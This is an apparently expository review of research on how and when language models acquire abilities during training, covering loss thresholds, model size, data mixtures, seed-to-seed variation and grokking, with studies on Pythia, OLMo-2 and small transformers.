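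The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues suggests why models of different sizes still score similarly on broad benchmarks at the same loss. If all models learn skills in roughly the same order, the loss indicates how many of those skills a model has learned, whether its size or its training length set the limit. A single skill's place in that order can vary, though. Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size, trained with different seeds, learned to answer the same prompt at quite different times.

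Even when an ability reliably appears at a particular loss, the threshold doesn't explain why it appears there. During the plateau in sparse parity training, for example, a network that has just started has nearly the same loss as one that is about to learn the task, although their weights differ.

Researchers have found a comparable internal signal in language models for one simple ability, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. This first requires an attention head that attends to the previous token. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks this head in five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In four of the five, it gave earlier warning of the ability than the best loss threshold the researchers could choose with hindsight. In OLMo-2, another open model, the head was present after 1 billion training tokens, before the model could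 copy, and the ability had appeared by 21 billion.

One of the 70-million-parameter Pythia models later lost part of the ability. Its score for the attention pattern that does the copying fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A fixed loss threshold could explain this drop only if the model's loss had risen again.

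## Do larger models learn an ability sooner, or learn what smaller models never do?

Matching models by loss doesn't show how long each one took to reach that loss, or whether a smaller model would ever have reached it. Baherwani and colleagues measured learning times directly in fifty Pythia runs, ten each at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Most of these come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 runs to the original suite. Each run, regardless of model size, lasted 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total.

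### The first correct answer

The researchers tested one prompt at a time. In their repetition task, the prompt is a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. A model passes if it gives the missing token the highest probability. For each run that passed at the end of training, they searched for the first checkpoint that passed.

All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied widely among runs of the same size. A run that never learns the task has no learning time, so averaging over only the successful runs makes small models look faster than they are.

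Three other prompts gave similar results. One tested completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, which even small models learned early. Another tested continuing a numbered list. The third tested indirect object identification, in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Even models around the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) often lacked this ability.

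The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain that, because probability is a continuous measure. But most checkpoints are 2 billion tokens apart, so the change could have taken hundreds of steps.

### What changes at the jump

An attention head passes on information from earlier tokens in proportion to the weight it gives each one. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these weights alone account for the jump. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that passed and recorded each head's weights, called its attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before it, forcing one head at a time to use the later pattern. They left everything else in the earlier checkpoint unchanged, including the information that the head weighted.

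They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, leaving out heads that had mainly shifted their attention to the first token. Forcing the later patterns on the top 16 heads together removed most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and using fewer heads had less effect. On the repetition task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

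The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do the rest of the task once its attention was in the right place. This is good evidence that attention was the last missing part, though some of the effect comes from choosing the best heads on the same prompt used for the test. It is weaker evidence about earlier parts of the plateau, because the patched checkpoint comes from the very end.

The test also can't explain why larger models learn sooner, because it compares two checkpoints of one model. It can't show whether a 14-million-parameter model that never learned to repeat could do so with the right attention patterns, because that model has no later, successful checkpoint to take them from.

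### Sudden prompts and smooth averages

Even within a single run, accuracy on different prompts for the same task jumps at different times. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model goes from wrong to right on each within 2 billion tokens. If these jumps are spread evenly between 50 and 250 billion tokens, the average score rises steadily by one percentage point every 2 billion tokens, although the model learns each question suddenly. The OPT models' gradual gains on BIG-Bench tasks could also be averages of sudden jumps.

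If all the questions depended on one missing component, the average would jump too. The copying prompts seem to share some components but not all. In seven runs of a 410-million-parameter model, the 16 most important heads for one copying prompt typically included about six of the 16 for another, compared with one or two expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns how to copy all at once, but learns separately when to copy.

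The same averaging applies across model sizes, so a benchmark score can rise smoothly with size even if each question has a sharp size threshold.

### Where extra size stops helping

All of these models have fewer than half a billion parameters, and the advantage of size may not extend far beyond that. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple language tasks. On each task, increasing the model's size beyond a certain point did not make it learn faster. That point was 70 million parameters for choosing between "he" and "she" to match a name, and 160 million for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

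On indirect object identification, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, but all the others performed about equally well by the end of training. A plot of final performance against model size would therefore show a jump between 70 and 160 million parameters and little change after that.

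This is compatible with the fifty smaller runs, which cover the range where size still helped. The two groups also used different criteria. Tigges and colleagues measured how much higher a model scored "Mary" than "John", whereas Baherwani and colleagues required "Mary" to score higher than every other token.

Tigges and colleagues think the attention heads behind each ability limit how quickly models learn it. In most of the models, heads that continue repeated sequences formed after about 2 billion tokens. Heads that copy the right name formed after 2 to 8 billion. All Pythia models train on the same text, so these patterns are equally frequent in training at every size. The similar timing therefore fits the quantization model's assumption that a skill's frequency determines when a model learns it. Small differences in timing would be hard to detect, though, because there are no checkpoints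 between steps 512 and 1,000 (about 1 to 2 billion tokens).

### Comparing countries

Some abilities take far longer to learn. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-2 models which of two countries has the larger area. They tested 26 checkpoints at each of four sizes, up to 32 billion parameters.

A model can do fairly well on this task without knowing any areas. Large countries tend to come up more often in text, so picking the more familiar name beats chance. Chan and colleagues tested what the answers depended on by fitting a regression to each checkpoint's choices, using the countries' true areas, how often each country had appeared in the training text so far, and their order in the prompt. They measured each factor's importance by how much the regression's accuracy dropped without it.

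At all four sizes, the answers first depended on frequency and then on order. Only the two largest models went on to use the areas.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training steps | Begins to use true areas | Final accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.91 million | not observed | 60.9 |
| 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 0.93 million | not observed | 64.7 |
| 13 billion | 5.0 trillion | 0.60 million | about 1 trillion tokens | 74.4 |
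| 32 billion | 5.0 trillion | 0.60 million | about 400 billion tokens | 84.5 |

Accuracy alone would have been misleading. After only 17 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68 per cent by favouring familiar names, which was higher than its score at the end of training. A model that always picks the first country scores exactly 50 per cent, because the test includes every pair in both orders.

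Both smaller models trained on almost four times as many tokens as the 13-billion-parameter model needed, and took many more steps, so they didn't fail for lack of data. Compute doesn't explain the difference either. By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, the two successful models had each used nearly $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations when they began to use the areas, while the 7-billion-parameter model used twice that over its whole run.

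### What "never" means when training stops

A finite training run can't prove that a model is too small to ever learn an ability, so a run that ends without the ability is a censored observation in statistical terms, like a patient who is still alive at the end of a medical study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* records a skill that a model hasn't learned after 1 trillion tokens as learned at 1,001 billion, which is only a placeholder. The placeholder works for the paper's purpose of ranking skills by when models learn them. The order was similar across models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

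A model may fail to learn an ability only because it wasn't trained for long enough. In OLMo-2, the 13-billion-parameter model needed about 1 trillion tokens to learn and the 32-billion-parameter model about 400 billion, so learning time was roughly inversely proportional to size. If that held for smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 1.9 trillion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model about 13 trillion. The smallest model's failure after 4 trillion tokens would then be expected, and would not be evidence of a capacity floor.

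The 7-billion-parameter model trained for about twice its predicted learning time without learning the ability, which is some evidence that the ability requires a larger model. But the prediction is based on two rough learning times, and there was only one run at each size. An unlucky seed could also explain the failure, since runs of the same size differed widely in Pythia.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the two smaller models lack the capacity for the task, but their own experiments with much smaller models suggest that this conclusion needs qualifying. They trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens, repeated twice, and replaced some of the text with correct comparisons of countries. When comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the text, the models never learned to use the areas. At 0.1 per cent, they began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and at 1 per cent,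 within the first 1,000. In another run at 1 per cent, they left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparisons, and the model used the areas about as much on those pairs as on the others.

A model with 163 million parameters can therefore learn to compare countries if enough of its training data covers such comparisons. The OLMo-2 models had to learn both the facts and the comparison from ordinary text, while learning everything else. If there is a minimum size below which OLMo-2 models cannot learn this task, it depends on their mixture of training data as well as on the task.

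Short runs can also make a learnable task look impossible. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, and none learned the repetition task. All ten Pythia runs of that size learned it, but with up to 300 billion tokens. The difference in training text may also have contributed. Some of the short runs began with artificial sequences instead of text. These models tended to learn to complete a repeated word earlier, even counting the tokens in those sequences, so a model's size alone doesn't determine when it learns.

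### When rare facts aren't worth the space

A small model can also fail at a task however long it trains, even though it has enough capacity to learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's date and city of birth, university, degree subject and employer. Models with 14 to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, 10 to 40 per cent of which came from 320,000 biographies. Small models recalled almost nothing from the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to over 60 per cent, and this threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

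Longer training barely helped a 70-million-parameter model when biographies made up a fifth of its data. After 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length, it had seen each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. When Gu and colleagues reduced the share of biographies from 80 to 40 per cent, the number of training steps needed grew in proportion to the biographies' rarity. Below 40 per cent, it grew much faster. At a share of 25 per cent, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took more than twice as many steps as even an exponential curve would give.

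They explain the threshold as a problem of packing a limited space. Let $M$ be the amount of information a model can store, and suppose that its avoidable loss on web text is $A/M^{\alpha}$. If biographies are a share $r$ of the data, using one more unit of storage for web text lowers the total loss by

$$(1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Using it for facts from the biographies lowers the loss by $rp$, where $p$ is how often each fact comes up within them. In a small model, web text gives the larger saving, so the best use of all its space is to ignore the biographies. The two savings are equal at

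$$M^* = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,\alpha A}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

Above $M^*$, every additional unit of space goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. The model's use of its space changes abruptly, although its total loss falls smoothly. When all the data consist of equally common facts, no other data compete with them for space, and the number of facts a model stores grows in proportion to its size.

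Gu and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 biographies with very unequal frequencies. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283 from the loss on web text. With that value, the formula predicts that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 19 times rarer. The measured figure was about 14 times. The theory assumes a perfectly trained model, so it has no escape time and doesn't predict how long learning takes above the threshold.

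Discarding data gave even clearer evidence that small models have unused capacity. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when these were a small share of the training data. After the researchers removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, a model could answer 37 per cent of questions about the original set. The model already had room for those facts, but each had appeared too rarely for the model to learn it.

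Learning to calculate the slope between two points had the same kind of threshold, in both model size and data mixture. The country comparisons could be another example, because the training data may have had too little relevant text to be worth the space in a 7-billion-parameter model. That would fit the results at 163 million parameters, but nobody has varied the amount of comparison text at OLMo-2's scale. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to be less visible on varied real data, where each fact or skill has its own threshold.

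### The same score by a different method

A larger model that reaches a high score sooner hasn't necessarily learned the same thing sooner. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. The correct continuation of "hat key" is "key" after an example such as "cup pen pen", and "hat" after "cup pen cup".

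One experiment tested whether a network represents the rule separately from the particular tokens. It changed the network's internal activity at the third token of the example by subtracting the average activity for one rule and adding the average for the other. If the network's answer switches to the one the other rule would give, the network is using an abstract representation of the rule.

With a vocabulary of only 50 tokens, a network with 85.9 million parameters reached 95 per cent accuracy quickly, but at that point the intervention never switched its answers. Its early solution relied on statistics of individual tokens. The abstract representation appeared only after about 6.5 times as much training. A network with 530,000 parameters took more steps than the large one to solve the task, but by then the intervention switched 96 per cent of its answers.

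Li and Webb suggest that the small network was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. This is plausible, although they compared only two networks, which also differed in depth and number of attention heads. With 500 or more tokens in the vocabulary, the larger network's accuracy and abstract representation developed together. A researcher who measured only when accuracy rose on the small vocabulary would wrongly conclude that the larger network had learned the rule sooner, when it had instead learned a shortcut.

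### Drawing out an ability with fine-tuning

A model can also fail a test because the test gives it too little help. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the smallest model stayed at or near chance throughout training when prompted with only a few examples. The two larger models rose above chance before training ended.

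Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own type of question made scores start improving at weaker checkpoints, and using more fine-tuning examples made them start improving at still weaker ones. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model also scored above chance, so it wasn't too small to learn these tasks. At the same pre-training loss, fine-tuning helped all three model sizes about equally.

Snell and colleagues used this pattern to forecast the loss at which larger models would begin to improve without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, fitted a curve relating the amount of data to the loss at which improvement began, and extended it down to the handful of examples in a prompt. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the actual loss. For MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter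 of the compute of the first successful model. For the other two benchmarks, it needed models that had used about half.

The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that pre-training would have made anyway or brings out an ability that was already there. The forecasts worked in either case, but the answer affects how to interpret a small model's failure. If the ability was already there, the small model had already learned it when it failed the test. If fine-tuning created the ability, the model had only the capacity to learn it, and might never have done so from ordinary text.

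Snell and colleagues also forecast when models would begin to improve on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. They expected improvement to begin at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would require a model with roughly 325 billion parameters. That estimate depends on how long the model trains, since a somewhat smaller one might reach the same loss with more tokens.

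## How much of a jump between model sizes is chance?

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size because repeating large runs is expensive. If only some runs of a given size learn an ability, the shape of the plot depends partly on chance. When the run at one size happens to miss the ability and the run at the next size happens to learn it, the plot looks as if there were a threshold between them.

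### One run at each size

Suppose there are four model sizes at which 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of runs learn a task. Runs that learn it score 90 per cent on a test, and the others score 5 per cent. The table shows the average score over many runs and the results of two developers who each trained one model per size.

| Model size | Runs that learn the task, per cent | Average score | First developer | Second developer |
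|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20 | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 40 | 39 | 5 | 90 |
| Third | 60 | 56 | 90 | 5 |
| Largest | 80 | 73 | 90 | 90 |

Using the same methods, the first developer sees a threshold between the second and third sizes, while the second developer sees the ability appear, vanish and come back. The probability of the first pattern is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8$, or 23 per cent, and that of the second is 10 per cent.

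Single runs produce one clean switch from failure to success 54 per cent of the time. If two developers both see a clean switch, they will disagree about where it is nearly two-thirds of the time. Size does matter in this example, since each step up in size raises the chance of success by the same amount. Between the second and third sizes, success becomes more common than failure, so the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. The average rises by only 17 points there, as it does at every step.

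A single failure is also weak evidence about a model size, because retraining at the same size could produce an ability that the first run lacked. At the second size, even five runs would all fail about 8 per cent of the time. Measuring the odds takes many runs. With $n$ runs at each size, the standard error of the difference between a 40 and a 60 per cent success rate is about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference reaches twice its standard error at nearly 50 runs per size.

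### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two tasks, with 200 networks per size on addition and 250 per size on counting. They varied width and depth separately, and tested each network on examples longer than any it had trained on. In the addition task, the training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. In the counting task, the network had to write out every number from a given start to a given end, with up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

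At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one very low and one very high. As the networks grew, the most common score on addition jumped. The average score and the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent changed more gradually, except between two and three layers.

The researchers also drew scaling plots for individual seeds on the counting task. Seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 a nearly straight line. They picked these two as the most extreme of 250, so the pair shows the range chance can produce rather than a typical difference. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so following one seed across sizes amounts to picking one run at random from each size.

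Chance can also make an ability seem to disappear. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the share of successful runs fell over a range of widths and then recovered, while the successful runs kept getting better as width increased. Someone with one run per width could easily conclude that larger networks were worse at counting, when they were only less likely to learn the general way of counting.

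We would expect the odds of success to change gradually if success depends on a lucky start, as in the lottery-ticket account of parity by Edelman and colleagues.

### The first size at which any run succeeds

On addition, every run failed at the smallest sizes, so the odds of success did not increase steadily from the smallest size up. Some runs scored very high once the networks had three layers or, in the separate series that varied width, two attention heads per layer, with no gradual rise in scores beforehand.

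Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the scores at each model size would have to move to match those at the largest size. This distance fell sharply when the first successes appeared and more slowly afterwards, including at the size where the most common score jumped. They suggest that the first successes mark the minimum capacity for the task. According to the paper's 2026 version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, this capacity is well below the size at which most seeds succeed.

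A scaling plot with one run per size will therefore tend to put the capacity floor too high. If a tenth of runs succeed just above the floor, a single run misses the ability nine times out of ten. Even when all of 200 runs fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so success below a floor found this way may be very rare rather than impossible.

The counting task has a clearer minimum size. All one-layer networks, whatever their width, failed on sequences of 60 numbers, although they were nearly perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on. With two layers, about three-quarters of runs succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would usually show a jump there, and that jump would reflect a real difference between the sizes. Chance accounts for much of the apparent threshold in some series and little of it in others, and researchers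 can distinguish these cases only by repeating runs.

### Do the clusters come from the scoring rule?

Both tasks count an answer as correct only if every part of it is right, and this scoring rule alone could produce two clusters. A network that gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.999 solves 96 per cent of sums, while one with a probability of 0.9 solves 1.5 per cent. If runs were spread evenly between those two probabilities, their scores would cluster near the ends of the scale.

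Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous measure. For each test example, they took the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token, and averaged these over examples. They used the lowest because errors are rare, and averaging over all tokens would hide them. The two clusters remained, clearly on addition and less so on counting, where the failing runs were more spread out. This measure has no cut-off, but it is still strict, because one badly predicted digit sets the score for the whole sum. Their later tests on language models used ordinary loss and are better evidence on this point.

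### Late or never

A failed run may have needed more time, or it may have settled on a solution that would never have passed the test. Let $q(N)$ be the probability that a run with $N$ parameters would ever find the general solution, and let $F_N(T)$ be the probability that such a run has found it after training of length $T$. The share of finished models with the ability is then

$$q(N)\,F_N(T(N)).$$

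A success rate of 40 per cent could mean that every run would eventually succeed and 40 per cent have done so already ($q = 1$, $F = 0.4$). It could also mean that 40 per cent of runs have succeeded and the rest never will ($q = 0.4$, $F = 1$). Longer training would raise the success rate to 100 per cent in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) gives an example in which chance affected only the timing of learning. A transformer with about 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 in all ten runs, but the jump came after anywhere from about 320 to 760 passes through the training data. If Ootani had stopped every run at 500 passes, some would have counted as failures even though they would have succeeded with more training. At least part of the random variation in the Pythia models' learning times is of this kind.

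Timing can also vary much less. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports five runs for each of ten training set-ups that produced grokking. The standard deviation of the time to generalise was typically 8 per cent of the mean, and at most 18 per cent. But in the set-up with the highest figure, chance could still decide whether a network generalised within the limit of 150,000 steps.

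The effect of an 8 per cent spread in escape times on a scaling plot depends on how training length and escape time change with model size. If the escape times follow a bell curve, the success rate rises from about 2 to 98 per cent as $T/t^*$ goes from 0.84 to 1.16, where $t^*$ is now the average escape time. With a constant $t^*$ and a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, this rise requires 1.4 times as many parameters. If every model trains for the same length and $t^*$ falls as $N^{-0.2}$, it requires five times as many. Several models in a family could then fall in the range where chance determines whether they succeed.

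The failures on addition and counting look more like chance in outcome. Zhao and colleagues trained their networks until they had converged on the training data, so the failing runs were not stuck on a plateau in training loss, as a parity network is before it learns the task. A method that works only up to 35 digits fits the training examples as well as one that works at any length, so the training loss does little to move a network from the first method to the second.

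Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) had seen the same thing in fewer runs, in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. Ten transformers, each with 25 million parameters, all reached a training loss close to zero and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly. Their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely, although the best got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. The researchers then combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Both affected the results, though some starting weights did well with almost any order. On parity with fresh data, by comparison, the starting weights determined most of the variation in timing.

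A model that still fails a task when its training has converged may learn it with more training. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) returned to grammar tasks on which earlier researchers had reported accuracies below 20 per cent. Those researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off. With much longer training, average accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds reached 80 per cent.

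Some of the failed runs on addition might also have succeeded with more training, since Zhao and colleagues trained for at most 30,000 steps. But they used no weight decay on this task, and weight decay is one of the things that keep a network changing after it has fitted its data. In Ootani's experiments, increasing weight decay raised the success rate from 20 to 90 per cent, but increasing it further reduced the rate to zero. Most of the failed addition runs therefore seem unlikely to have recovered later, though only longer training could settle this.

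Baherwani and colleagues argue that the success rates in Zhao and colleagues' work rise with model size because larger models learn the necessary attention patterns earlier and more reliably. This is plausible, but learning earlier and learning more reliably are different explanations, and only the second would help with networks that have already converged on a method that doesn't generalise.

Two runs with the same seed can also end differently. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. The outcome switched in 49 of 300 paired runs, but the overall success rate didn't detectably change. In single runs, it had looked as if the thread count itself controlled whether the network generalised.

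### Two rules of grammar

Chance differences in outcome are easiest to see when a network could learn either of two definite rules. In the question-formation task, a network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. English speakers move the auxiliary of the main clause, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fit both rules, but the test includes only sentences on which the rules differ, so a network scores 100 per cent if it follows the English rule and zero if it follows the simpler one.

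Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks in each set-up, adding sentences to the data that favoured one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of these sentences favoured the English rule, networks with three layers formed a single cluster at around 70 per cent accuracy, and few reached 100. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger networks applied a rule consistently, but which one still depended on the seed. If 70 per cent of the larger networks had learned the English rule, mean accuracy would have been about 70 per cent at both sizes, and the average would not have shown the change.

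Changing the data mixture had a more abrupt effect. Average accuracy rose from near zero to about 80 per cent when the share of sentences favouring the English rule reached 10 per cent. The odds of success changed sharply, so averaging over seeds didn't smooth out the jump. The runs at 10 per cent still split into two clusters.

Some runs never settle on either rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, an earlier study of the same task, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 networks on each of several data mixtures. Every network scored 100 per cent on sentences like those in training. The runs with stable test accuracy ended at zero or 100 per cent, while the test accuracy of others swung back and forth during training. An unstable run's final score depends on when training stops, and longer training wouldn't necessarily improve it.

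### Language models

Training even a fairly small language model from scratch dozens of times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with a trained one, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different sets of random weights. They then trained these models on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. The questions made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the data.

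Accuracy and loss on MMLU both fell into clusters, and the loss even separated groups of low-scoring models that accuracy had lumped together. If coarse scoring had created the clusters, one would expect the loss to show fewer of them, not more. The training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth hump, so two models could have similar training loss and still differ on the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter version showed similar clusters, but with only 20 runs per mixture.

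Replacing only some of the weights is a poor substitute for full retraining, though. All 80 models kept the same weights in their earlier layers, and their training included far more multiple-choice questions than ordinary text does. The random weights were in the layers that turn stored knowledge into an answer. MMLU tests both knowledge of the subject and the ability to reply with the letter of the right option, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the usual jump in scores to the second skill. The clusters may therefore reflect luck in relearning the answer format, with little difference in knowledge.

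Full retraining has so far shown much less variation in overall scores. Among the fifty runs in *PolyPythias*, benchmark accuracy was consistent across seeds at each size, except for two 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. But on several harder benchmarks every model scored at chance, so there were no successful runs to form a second cluster.

Runs with similar total scores can also differ on individual questions. If each run had an independent 50 per cent chance of learning each of 1,000 questions, the total scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The answers of two Pythia runs of the same model size typically had an agreement score of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing on questions that neither model had learned.

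In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten much larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their starting weights. On most of 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was less than one percentage point. A gap of tens of points between two model sizes is far too large to come from this kind of variation.

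On MMLU, however, the ten models averaged 25.9 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They scored 37.5 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters, so they knew some of the material. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on similar data suddenly improved on the standard version after about 800 billion tokens, as measured by both accuracy and a continuous score. The ten smaller models were trained on only about a quarter as many tokens. Their similar MMLU scores show that they were all still on the plateau, but not whether they would have improved at the same time, at different times or not at all with more training.
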